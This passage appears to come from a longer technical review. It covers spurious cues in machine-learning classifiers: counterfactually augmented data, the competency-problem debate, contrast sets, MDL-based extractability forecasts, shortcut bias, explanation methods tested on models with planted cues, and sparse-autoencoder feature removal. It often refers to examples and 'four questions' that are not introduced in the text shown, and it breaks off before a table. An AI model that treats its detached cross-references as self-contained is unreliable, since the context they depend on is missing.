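Training on edits that expose a model's reliance on a cue might remove that reliance. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Training data that includes such revisions is called *counterfactually augmented data*.

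A simple word-based classifier trained on the original reviews learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Someone who rewrites a negative review of a horror film to make it positive has no reason to delete "horror". In the combined set of original and revised reviews, the word therefore appears about equally often with both labels and no longer predicts the label.

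The classifier scored 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, no better than guessing. After training on both kinds, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. BERT dropped much less, from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on revised ones. On sentence pairs, however, even a BERT trained on all of SNLI fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when workers revised the premise.

The revisions contain cues of their own. A word-based classifier trained only on revised reviews scored 91.2% on other revised reviews and 58.3% on originals. Results also depend on who writes the revisions. A BERT trained on 19,000 reviews lost 4.9 points on the crowd's revisions. Gardner and colleagues tested a BERT with the same set-up, and it lost 9.6 points on experts' revisions of the same reviews.

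Researchers disagree about whether augmented data helps off-distribution. Kaushik and colleagues tested their sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and augmentation nearly always helped. For example, BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on 3,400 original and revised film reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 originals.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such benefit for sentence pairs. They trained RoBERTa on either 8,300 original and revised pairs or 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the two versions did about equally well on MNLI. On items with a misleading negation, the augmented version did worse than the ordinary one, and worse even than a version trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone. Minimal edits reuse most of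 the original wording, so the augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why augmentation can do harm. Edits remove a model's reliance on whatever the editors leave unchanged, including target features they didn't think of. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the editor turns an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. The number of children stays the same under both labels, just as "horror" does in the film reviews. If every edit changes the verb, a model learns to ignore the number and will miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

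They prove a version of this for a linear model with a cue and two groups of target features, where editors change only the first group. Let the total strength of the target features, measured as the squared length of their mean vector, be 1. If the edited group accounts for less than about 0.77 of that total, then on test data where the cue no longer correlates with the label, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them.

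Their experiments with RoBERTa fit the explanation. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data scored 69.3% on the negation edits. With the number of examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training set covered more types of edit. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write looser, more varied revisions, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than people's minimal edits did.

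The crowd's edits also strengthened an old artifact, the link between negation words and contradiction. Hypotheses containing a negation word were contradictions more often in the augmented data than in the original pairs. On MNLI items where a negation word does not signal a contradiction, Joshi and He found that the model trained on the augmented data scored 55.7%, while the one trained without the edits scored 63.3%.

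### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

So far, people have decided which features count as cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a rule that would make the decision automatic. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should carry information about the label, and they call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*. Under this rule, every correlation between one word and a label is spurious, even for "amazing" in a film review. The word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge the review by that word alone.

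Biased data collection can be modeled as selective rejection. Suppose a word is equally common with positive and negative labels, but the person collecting examples throws out a share *r* of the negative examples that contain it. For every positive example with the word, 1 − *r* negative ones remain, so the share of positive labels among examples with the word is 1/(2 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, that is two-thirds. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to one-half, and it makes the imbalance easier to detect.

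The test for an artifact compares the observed share *p̂* of a label among the *n* occurrences of a word with the share *p*₀ expected without bias:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

SNLI has three labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3. If 40% of the examples containing a word are neutral, *z* is 1.4 for 100 occurrences and 14 for 10,000. Because Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of roughly 5. Many more words exceeded it than appeared in earlier lists of artifacts. Those above the threshold included very common words such as "for" and "to" (neutral) and "there" and "near" (entailment).

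One experiment tested whether models had absorbed these correlations by giving a classifier trained on SNLI a single word as its entire input. The words most strongly associated with a label raised that label's probability by an average of 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the least associated words. A one-word input is very unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

The same test may explain the parser's failure. Many of the verb and preposition pairs in its contrast set correlate with one attachment in the training data. This correlation was calculated only after the contrast set was made, but someone could have calculated it before testing the parser and predicted that the parser would keep the usual attachment when the rest of the phrase called for the other.

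The theory also implies that edits remove single-word artifacts if, for each word, about half the edits that touch it change the label. This result depends on strong independence assumptions, which the researchers admit are unrealistic. The contrast-set edits to BoolQ came close to half, with a median of 43%, and almost all the correlations between words and labels disappeared. Every edit to the film reviews changed the label, and the correlations were no weaker afterwards.

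Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the rule groups together correlations that behave very differently. Suppose that reviewers tend to like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would not change what a reviewer thinks of the food, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would. Reviewers elsewhere could also easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. The statistical test flags both words, but only reliance on "pizza" is likely to cause errors in a new setting.

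A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose positive reviews are split evenly between "is great" and "isn't disappointing", and negative ones between "is disappointing" and "isn't great". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation can only suggest which features might be a problem, and that someone who knows the task must decide whether they are. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that in language tasks the label usually depends to some extent on the feature suspected of being spurious.

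Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, criticise the practice of balancing datasets to remove correlations, which they describe as an arms race between models and the people who balance the data. They point out that phrases can act as cues just as words do, so there is no principled reason to balance only single words. But balancing pairs of words, then longer phrases, would eventually remove the meaning that a model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest reconsidering large training sets altogether.

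Eisenstein's objection seems more important for forecasting, because a list of thousands of correlated words does not help much in predicting failures unless one also knows which correlations will change in the new setting.

### Do contrast scores predict failures on natural shifts?

Edited examples are artificial, and what matters in practice is how a model does on new, unedited text. A good test would take many models never trained on edits and check whether contrast consistency or ordinary accuracy better predicts their accuracy on new sources. Ordinary accuracy would be hard to beat on the distribution shifts where Miller and colleagues found that it predicts accuracy on new data almost perfectly.

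The results of Kaushik and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. They trained five kinds of sentiment classifier, each with and without revised reviews, and tested them on reviews from three new sources. The version trained with revised reviews was always more accurate on revised reviews, and it was also more accurate on the new sources in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The version that was more accurate on original reviews did better on the new sources in only eight.

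For sentence pairs, a large gain on revised examples did not predict better results on MNLI. BERT trained on 8,300 original and revised pairs scored 67.1% on revised pairs, against 55.4% for a BERT trained on as many ordinary ones. On MNLI, however, Joshi and He found that BERT scored nearly the same with revised pairs in training (60.2%) as without them (59.7%), and RoBERTa scored lower with them (70.0% versus 73.8%). Accuracy on ordinary pairs, which had slightly favoured training without revised pairs, was closer to the MNLI results.

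Neither comparison is an entirely fair test of contrast sets, because the augmented models had trained on revisions and were bound to do well on more of them. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) reports the same effect for questions about images, where training on automatically edited questions raised two models' scores on the contrast sets. A contrast score probably stops being a useful forecast once a model has trained on similar edits.

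Wu, Zhang and Li (2021), in *Practical Assessment of Generalization Performance Robustness for Deep Networks via Contrastive Examples*, found that across image models, errors on randomly transformed training images correlated closely with results on the test set. Because this was an ordinary test set, the correlation is only limited evidence about natural shifts.

There may be no general answer. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that if a model's predictions stay the same under irrelevant changes, what that guarantees in a new setting depends on how the data arose, particularly whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. The label causes the text in SNLI, where workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, while the text causes the label when someone reads existing reviews and labels them.

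Gardner and colleagues claim only that contrast sets have "negative predictive power". If a model fails a set, that proves it gets some inputs near the pivot wrong, but passing proves very little about nearby inputs that the set doesn't include.

### Repeats and close variants in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar all-or-nothing score to current models. It has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four, on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. The variants keep the logic of the task but need not change the answer, so they are not strictly contrast sets.

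Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A stricter score is the chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, four for each prompt in a family. The same five models averaged 86% on this score.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 tries in a row right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it kept getting wrong. Errors on different prompts within a family, however, were close to independent. For the top 12 models, the family score was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would be if errors on the four prompts were fully independent. A model's failure on one prompt therefore only weakly predicts its behaviour, even on a close variant.

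Other models' failures on the same prompt are more informative. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, including models from all three companies tested. Models gave 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three prompts combined.

These figures do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several slightly older models had failed, whereas people who build contrast sets deliberately avoid choosing examples because a model fails them. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get four in a row right 68% of the time, but nobody tested them on the variants.

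Most of the errors look like capability failures. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and a second judge gave a nearly identical share. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle after the researchers had changed a key detail. A model that gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle is following a cue, much as the parser did with "demanded talks with".

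## How easily a feature is extracted, and which feature fine-tuning picks

A contrast set can only test a model that has already learned its task. It would be more useful to know beforehand which cue the model will adopt. Language models usually learn in two stages. *Pretraining* on a large body of text gives the model general-purpose internal representations, and *fine-tuning* then trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Researchers can examine the model between the two stages and try to predict which cue it will adopt during fine-tuning.

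BERT's failure on HANS shows why such a forecast might need more than the dataset. Pretrained BERT's representations contain information about who did what to whom, which a classifier can recover with over 90% accuracy. That information would be enough to tell that "the lawyer followed the judge" does not entail "the judge followed the lawyer". But after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT relies on word overlap. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that which feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contains against the cue.

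### Measuring ease in bits

A *probe* is a classifier that predicts some feature of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal representation. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of how easy a feature is to extract. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the language model ELMo to predict either a word's part of speech or a random tag fixed for each word. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the parts of speech (93.7%). With enough data, it could memorise which tag went with which word.

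Their alternative is *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the representations but not the labels. One way to calculate it works as follows:

1. Put the labelled examples in order and mark off growing slices. Voita and Titov's slices end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 100%.
2. Count the labels in the first slice at full price, which is log₂ *K* bits each if there are *K* possible labels. A yes-or-no label costs one bit.
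3. Train a probe on the first slice and use it to predict the labels up to the end of the next. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of *q*, that label costs −log₂ *q* bits.
4. Retrain the probe on all the examples so far, predict the next batch, and continue to the end. The MDL is the sum of all the costs.

Suppose 1,600 yes-or-no labels are split into slices that end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. For an easy feature, a probe trained on the first 100 examples might give every correct label a probability of 0.99. The first 100 labels then take 100 bits and the other 1,500 take about 22, for a total of 122. For a harder feature, the probability might be 0.5 after 100 examples, 0.6 after 200, 0.8 after 400 and 0.99 after 800. The total is then about 488 bits, even though the last probe is as accurate as the one for the easy feature. A low total therefore means that a probe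 can learn the feature from few examples.

On ELMo's lowest layer, encoding the real part-of-speech tags took 173,000 bits and encoding the random tags took 302,000. Minimum description length (MDL) therefore correctly ranked the real tags as easier to extract, which accuracy had failed to do.

### The ratio and the evidence

Lovering and colleagues compare the two features by dividing the cue's MDL by the target feature's MDL. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract than the cue.

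Most of their training examples either have both features and a positive label or have neither feature and a negative label. They then add some negative examples that contain the cue but not the target. The share of these in the training set, *p*, measures the evidence against the cue. If *p* is zero, the cue and the target fit the data equally well. If the ratio is low, a model should need a higher *p* before it stops relying on the cue.

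The first test used a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers, where the cue was the presence of a 2. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network made no errors on sequences that had the cue but not the target feature once *p* reached 0.1%. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large part of the training set contradicted the cue.

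In the main test, models had to classify English sentences as grammatical or not. In one version, the target was subject-verb agreement, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the cue. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned five models on each of 20 such pairs of features, with *p* between 0 and 50%.

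For each pair, they recorded the lowest *p* at which a model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. They then calculated the rank correlation between this amount and the ratio, which is −1 if a higher ratio always goes with less evidence. The cue's MDL alone provides a simpler forecast:

| Model | Correlation with the ratio | Correlation with the cue's MDL alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 |
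| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

The ratio did better for every model, though the difference was tiny for RoBERTa. Accuracy on familiar sentences would have helped little, because the models generally made few errors on sentences with both features or neither, however they handled sentences with only the cue. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, models tended to use the target even at *p* = 0, where nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured it.

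These results address the second of the four questions, whether a particular model will rely on a cue. The forecast comes before fine-tuning, but it is not fully independent of it. To measure the target's MDL in the English sentences, Lovering and colleagues trained classifiers to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the cue. They let all of the model's weights change, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model as it is. The measurement was close to a trial run of fine-tuning on exactly the sentences that separate the two features, so some correlation was to be expected.

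The method also requires someone to name both features and collect sentences that separate them. Anyone with those sentences could add them to the training data or test the finished model on them. In a later summary of the work, Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Showing this would require changing how extractable a feature is and then fine-tuning again.

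### The same forecast under reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the forecast by fine-tuning GPT-2 with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued film reviews from their opening words, and a second model scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 received more reward for positive text if the prompt contained the target feature, and more for negative text otherwise.

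This test is more independent than the grammar experiment, because the measurement comes from classifying prompts while the prediction is about what GPT-2 will write. A model that follows the cue may still write clearly positive text, but after the wrong prompts. This failure would resemble, on a smaller scale, that of the game agents that run to the end of the level and ignore the coin.

With no evidence against the cue, average reward on prompts that had only one of the two features rose with the ratio. Cruz and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation but do not give a coefficient. They also looked at how much evidence GPT-2 needed to earn a high reward on prompts with only the cue:

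| Target feature | Cue | Ratio | *p* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening hyphen | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Rating of 6 or more out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Opening hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with the target and cue swapped. GPT-2 could detect a hyphen far more easily than count spaces, so it needed no evidence when the hyphen was the target and a lot when it was the cue.

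The figure of 0.5 probably makes the result for spaces look too good. At *p* = 0.5, half the training prompts have only the cue and a quarter have neither feature, so negative text is correct for 75% of them. GPT-2's reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, where positive text was correct. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. If so, it had stopped following the hyphen without learning to count spaces.

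None of the training prompts had the target without the cue, so the training data could show that the cue was insufficient by itself, but not that it was irrelevant. A model could do perfectly well by writing positive text only when it detected both. More evidence against the cue consistently improved reward on target-only prompts in the ratings task, but results for the other tasks were mixed.

Cruz and colleagues considered only one cue at a time, while an ordinary fine-tuning set may contain many. They got similar results with a larger version of GPT-2 and with a reward based on toxicity, but even the larger GPT-2 is tiny by the standards of 2026. Because of hardware limits, they also reused the smaller model's MDLs for the larger one.

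The correlation excludes runs in which GPT-2 failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. A forecaster could apply the same filter, since such prompts occur in training. But this filter limits the correlation to runs in which training worked, so it can't be used to predict how often training will fail. Predicting how a whole dataset will change a modern language model is also a much larger problem than predicting which of two given features fine-tuning will pick.

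### When an easy feature beats a reliable one

In the experiments so far, the target feature always matched the label, and only the cue was sometimes wrong. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested what happens when both features are imperfect. They gave a five-layer network strings of 32 zeros and ones. A weighted sum of the digits in one half of the string was enough to extract the easy feature, while the hard feature depended on how the digits in the other half combined. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time.

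Hermann and Lampinen measured which feature a network relied on by testing it on strings in which only one feature still predicted the label. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was barely predictive, but mostly on the easy one when it was right 80% of the time, even though the hard feature would have led to fewer errors.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that a network's preferences can be partly visible before training. In image classifiers with random initial weights, colour was the easiest feature to read out, followed by shape and then texture. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, trained classifiers represented colour much more clearly than shape, and they likewise favoured shape over texture. The researchers suggest examining untrained models to predict, with little compute, which features training will pick.

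In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, how often it gives the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They made features more available by, for example, amplifying their signal in the input. They defined *shortcut bias* as a model's reliance on a cue minus the statistically best classifier's reliance on it, since even that classifier may use the cue somewhat.

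Linear models had almost no bias. Adding a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function produced one, and deeper networks had more. When the cue was amplified enough, networks favoured it over the target even though it was less predictive.

They also derived a formula for an idealised, very wide network with one hidden layer. For each feature, let *a* be its amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. A larger μ means higher predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ. A target that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a cue that is right 80% of the time has μ = 0.84, so the network is more sensitive to the cue once the cue's amplification exceeds about 1.5 times the target's. The derivation uses several approximations, so the formula is better evidence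 for the direction of the bias than for its size or the crossover point.

Experiments with photographs provide some of the causal evidence that the correlations lack. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of bird when the background also predicted the type. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. It improved when the researchers made the background less available, for example by enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour.

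Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the target. They placed one small image above another, with the cue in the top image and the target in the bottom one, and made the two always agree in training. They measured difficulty by *prediction depth*, the number of layers a network needs before its guess about an image settles. The average depth was 6.8 for photographs of aeroplanes and cars, 3.9 for pictures of coats and dresses, and 2.2 for handwritten zeros and ones.

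Murali and colleagues tested a network with clothing as the target by blanking out the cue. The network still got 99% of the clothing right when the cue had been photographs, but only 51%, no better than guessing, when it had been digits. Accuracy on familiar images was above 99% in both cases, so it did not predict this difference. Two further comparisons with other images gave almost the same results, except that with one easy cue the network averaged 69% instead of about 50%, and its four runs varied widely.

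Blanking a cue, like masking the leaked phrases in the court rulings, is a less demanding test than reversing it, so a network that scores 99% on this test might still make errors when the two images conflict. The experiment also used cues that were usually much easier or much harder than the target, and the results are probably less predictable when the two are similarly difficult.

How hard a feature is to extract depends on the model as well as the data. In the toy images of stars and moons, only some kinds of network could learn location. Murali and colleagues give a similar example, in which the position of a white patch reveals whether a digit is even or odd. A list of harmful cues is therefore valid only for a particular kind of model.

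### A guarantee for rules that use few features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask when a learned rule is certain to carry over to new data. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. It might have learned "answer correctly if the pixel is red and give the opposite answer if it is yellow". That rule fits the training data perfectly but is wrong about every image with a yellow pixel. Ordinary learning theory can't rule out such a rule, because the theory assumes new images come from the same distribution as the training images.

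Their solution is to favour *sparse* rules, which depend on few features. The sensible rule ignores the pixel, so it uses fewer features than the perverse one. The theorem assumes that the true rule uses at most *k* of the *n* available features. It applies to every rule that also uses at most *k* features and makes no mistakes on the training examples. With enough examples, it is very likely that all of these rules have an error rate of at most ε on new data, provided that the relevant features are distributed as before, even if everything else about the data changes.

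The number of examples required is roughly proportional to (*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε, where *d* measures how flexible the rules are. Because *n* appears only inside a logarithm, adding irrelevant features raises this number slowly. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log *n*. A more general version of the theorem allows the old and new distributions to differ somewhat, as long as they overlap, but requires more examples.

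The "relevant" features are all those that the true rule or the learned rule uses. The true rule's features alone would not be enough, because the cat-and-dog classifier that responds to the pixel fails when the pixel changes, even if the cats and dogs look the same.

For the snow detector, the guarantee depends on how the relevant features, the snow and the animal, occur together. It can therefore hold for a new camera but not for a set of photographs with many huskies in snow. Sparsity does not determine which rule the classifier learns, because "snow means wolf" uses one feature, and so does a rule based on the animal, if the animal's appearance counts as a single feature. When the cue and the target always coincide in training, something else must determine which one the classifier learns. The experiments on extractability suggest that it is often how easily each feature can be extracted.

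The theorem also guarantees only that a rule will succeed when the relevant features are unchanged. If they have changed, the rule may or may not fail.

Aaronson and colleagues include a test on census data, which they present only as an illustration. They trained simple models on people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then applied the models to Texas. Models using about 100 of the 711 available columns were 87.5% accurate on new Californians and 86.8% accurate on Texans. Models using about 600 were 87.7% accurate in California but 85.4% accurate in Texas. The differences are small, but choosing between the models by their accuracy in California would have meant selecting the one that did worse in Texas.

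### Removing a bias can make it easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that training a model not to rely on a cue can make the cue easier to extract from the model's representations. They studied methods that first train a weak model to capture a dataset's cues, then use it to train the main model. In one method, an example counts less the more confidently the weak model predicts its correct label, so the main model learns mostly from examples that can't be solved using the cues.

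This method raised BERT's accuracy from 39% with ordinary training to 74% on the HANS items where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. On the items where the subsequence rule fails, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 58%.

They measured how easily each cue could be extracted by dividing the number of bits needed without any learning by the MDL, so a higher ratio means an easier cue. For word overlap, the ratio was 1.9 in pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.9 after debiasing. For subsequences, it was 1.9, 3.2 and 4.7. Extractability and accuracy did not match exactly, since one of the other methods made overlap nearly as easy to extract (4.6) but reached only 53% on HANS.

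This may be because a model has to recognise overlap to treat overlapping sentences with more care. In any case, how easily a cue can be extracted from a fine-tuned model does not measure how much the model relies on it. This does not contradict Lovering and colleagues, who compared the extractability of the cue and the target before fine-tuning, but it means their method applies only before fine-tuning.

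The finding may also matter if someone fine-tunes a debiased model again for another task. If the relationship that Lovering and colleagues found still holds then, the model would need more evidence to override a cue that has become easier to extract, unless the target has become easier to extract too. A model that scores well on HANS could then still return to the overlap rule after further training.

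## Searching for cues nobody has named in advance

In the cases so far, researchers had a cue in mind before they tested for it. McCoy and colleagues wrote down the overlap rule, and Lovering and colleagues chose both the cue and the target. Someone checking a finished model may not know which cue to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it responds to a hospital's tag on the X-ray. They tested whether the usual tools for explaining a model's decisions would help her discover this.

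The models in this section are all classifiers, so the results bear only on the first three of the four questions.

### Explanations of models with a planted cue

Adebayo and colleagues planted the cues themselves, so they knew which models relied on them. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds from photographs. They added a text tag or stripes to the training images of one class, or blurred the background of those images.

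To measure a model's reliance on a cue, they added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes and calculated the share it now assigned to the cue's class. They called a model cue-reliant if that share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for all three cues.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. *Feature attribution* produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affected the output. *Concept activation* uses images the auditor has collected to illustrate a concept, such as a wrist or a tag, to estimate how strongly a class's score responds to that concept. *Training-point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced the model's output for a given image.

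They scored heatmaps by visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges for four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-reliant model on images with the cue / perfect heatmap of the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
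| Cue-reliant model / normal model, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Cue-reliant model / normal model, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal model on images with the cue / perfect heatmap of the cue | 0.46–0.61 | not given |

If the engineer happens to look at a tagged X-ray, the heatmap of a tag-reliant model will mark the tag fairly well. But a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it, because heatmaps also marked the tag on models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the simplest kind of heatmap matched the tag slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for tag-reliant ones (0.71). For blur, the heatmaps barely matched the blurred area even when the model relied on the blur.

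An engineer who does not suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of such images give no reliable warning. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of tag-reliant and normal models did differ, with weak similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39. However, two normal models might differ just as much, and an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

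Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. It missed blur even when they named it, and scores for ordinary concepts such as the wrist did not show that anything was wrong. Cutting images into segments automatically and treating each segment as a candidate concept can avoid the need to name cues in advance. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and did not work for stripes or blur.

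Training-point ranking works if the engineer picks a tagged image and notices that the most influential training images also have tags. A common check on such rankings measures how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. This share went up when the model relied on a cue, so the check can make a defective model look better.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People with no warning about possible cues gave the cue-reliant model a median of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of the three explanations, which is slightly more cautious but not a rejection. Among people who had a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected the model, with a median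 of 2. The students who noticed the snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier had an easier task because the snow was visible in the photographs.

Someone who already suspects a tag hardly needs an explanation. They can paste the tag onto other images and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to check their own models. Explanations would be most useful for cues that nobody suspects, but they did worst on those.

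### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.97 for similarity to a perfect heatmap of the cue. They propose training a second classifier, in place of an engineer, to predict from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a cue. If this classifier is right only half the time, the explanations probably contain no useful information about the cue.

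For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the judge on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30. On one set of simple shapes, its accuracy was 72% to 83% with heatmaps, 80% to 89% with influential training images, and 71% to 74% with concepts. On another set, heatmaps alone gave 99% to 100%. Heatmaps worked almost as well on that second set for images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, in which a person would see nothing unusual.

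Explanations can therefore contain much more information about a cue than people get out of them. But the judge was trained on 140 models, half of them with the same cue it had to detect, so the cue was unknown only to a human reader. To train such a judge, the engineer with the arthritis model would have to plant tags in models of her own, so she would already have to suspect the tag. It would be more useful to know whether a judge trained on some cues can recognise reliance on a different one. Even that judge would only show her that the model relies on some cue. She would still have to find out what the cue is to predict which X-rays the model will get wrong.

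### Removing features that look irrelevant

A list of readable candidates would save the auditor from having to think of cues. *Sparse autoencoders* are a way to produce one. A layer of a neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *activation*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation **a** as a weighted sum of features:

**a** ≈ *c*₁**f**₁ + *c*₂**f**₂ + … + *c*ₖ**f**ₖ + **b**

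Here **b** is a constant. There are more features than numbers in the activation, but training makes most of the weights *c* zero, so each input activates only a few features. People or language models can then describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature might respond to legal terms or the word "your".

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to remove cues from a classifier, a method they call SHIFT. They first estimate which features most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data. A person then reads through those features and marks the ones unrelated to the task. The researchers *ablate* the marked features, which means removing their contribution to the activation, and can then train the classifier a little further.

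Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. In the biased training set, gender matches profession; for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. With SHIFT, a person can remove a feature that responds to feminine pronouns, because it is clearly irrelevant to being a nurse. They found that this improved the classifier's performance on new data. The method doesn't need examples where profession and gender diverge, because a person judges which features are irrelevant.

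*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on an online forum, criticises this test as too simple. According to the post, the features that mattered respond to particular words. A cue made up of a few words is easy to recognise, and deleting those words could perhaps remove it. The criticism is about the dataset, so it leaves open whether SHIFT would work on cues that are harder to spot.

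An automated version has had little success on the same biographies. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the 20 features most closely related to gender from the activations of a small language model. They scored the result by the share of a gap that it closed:

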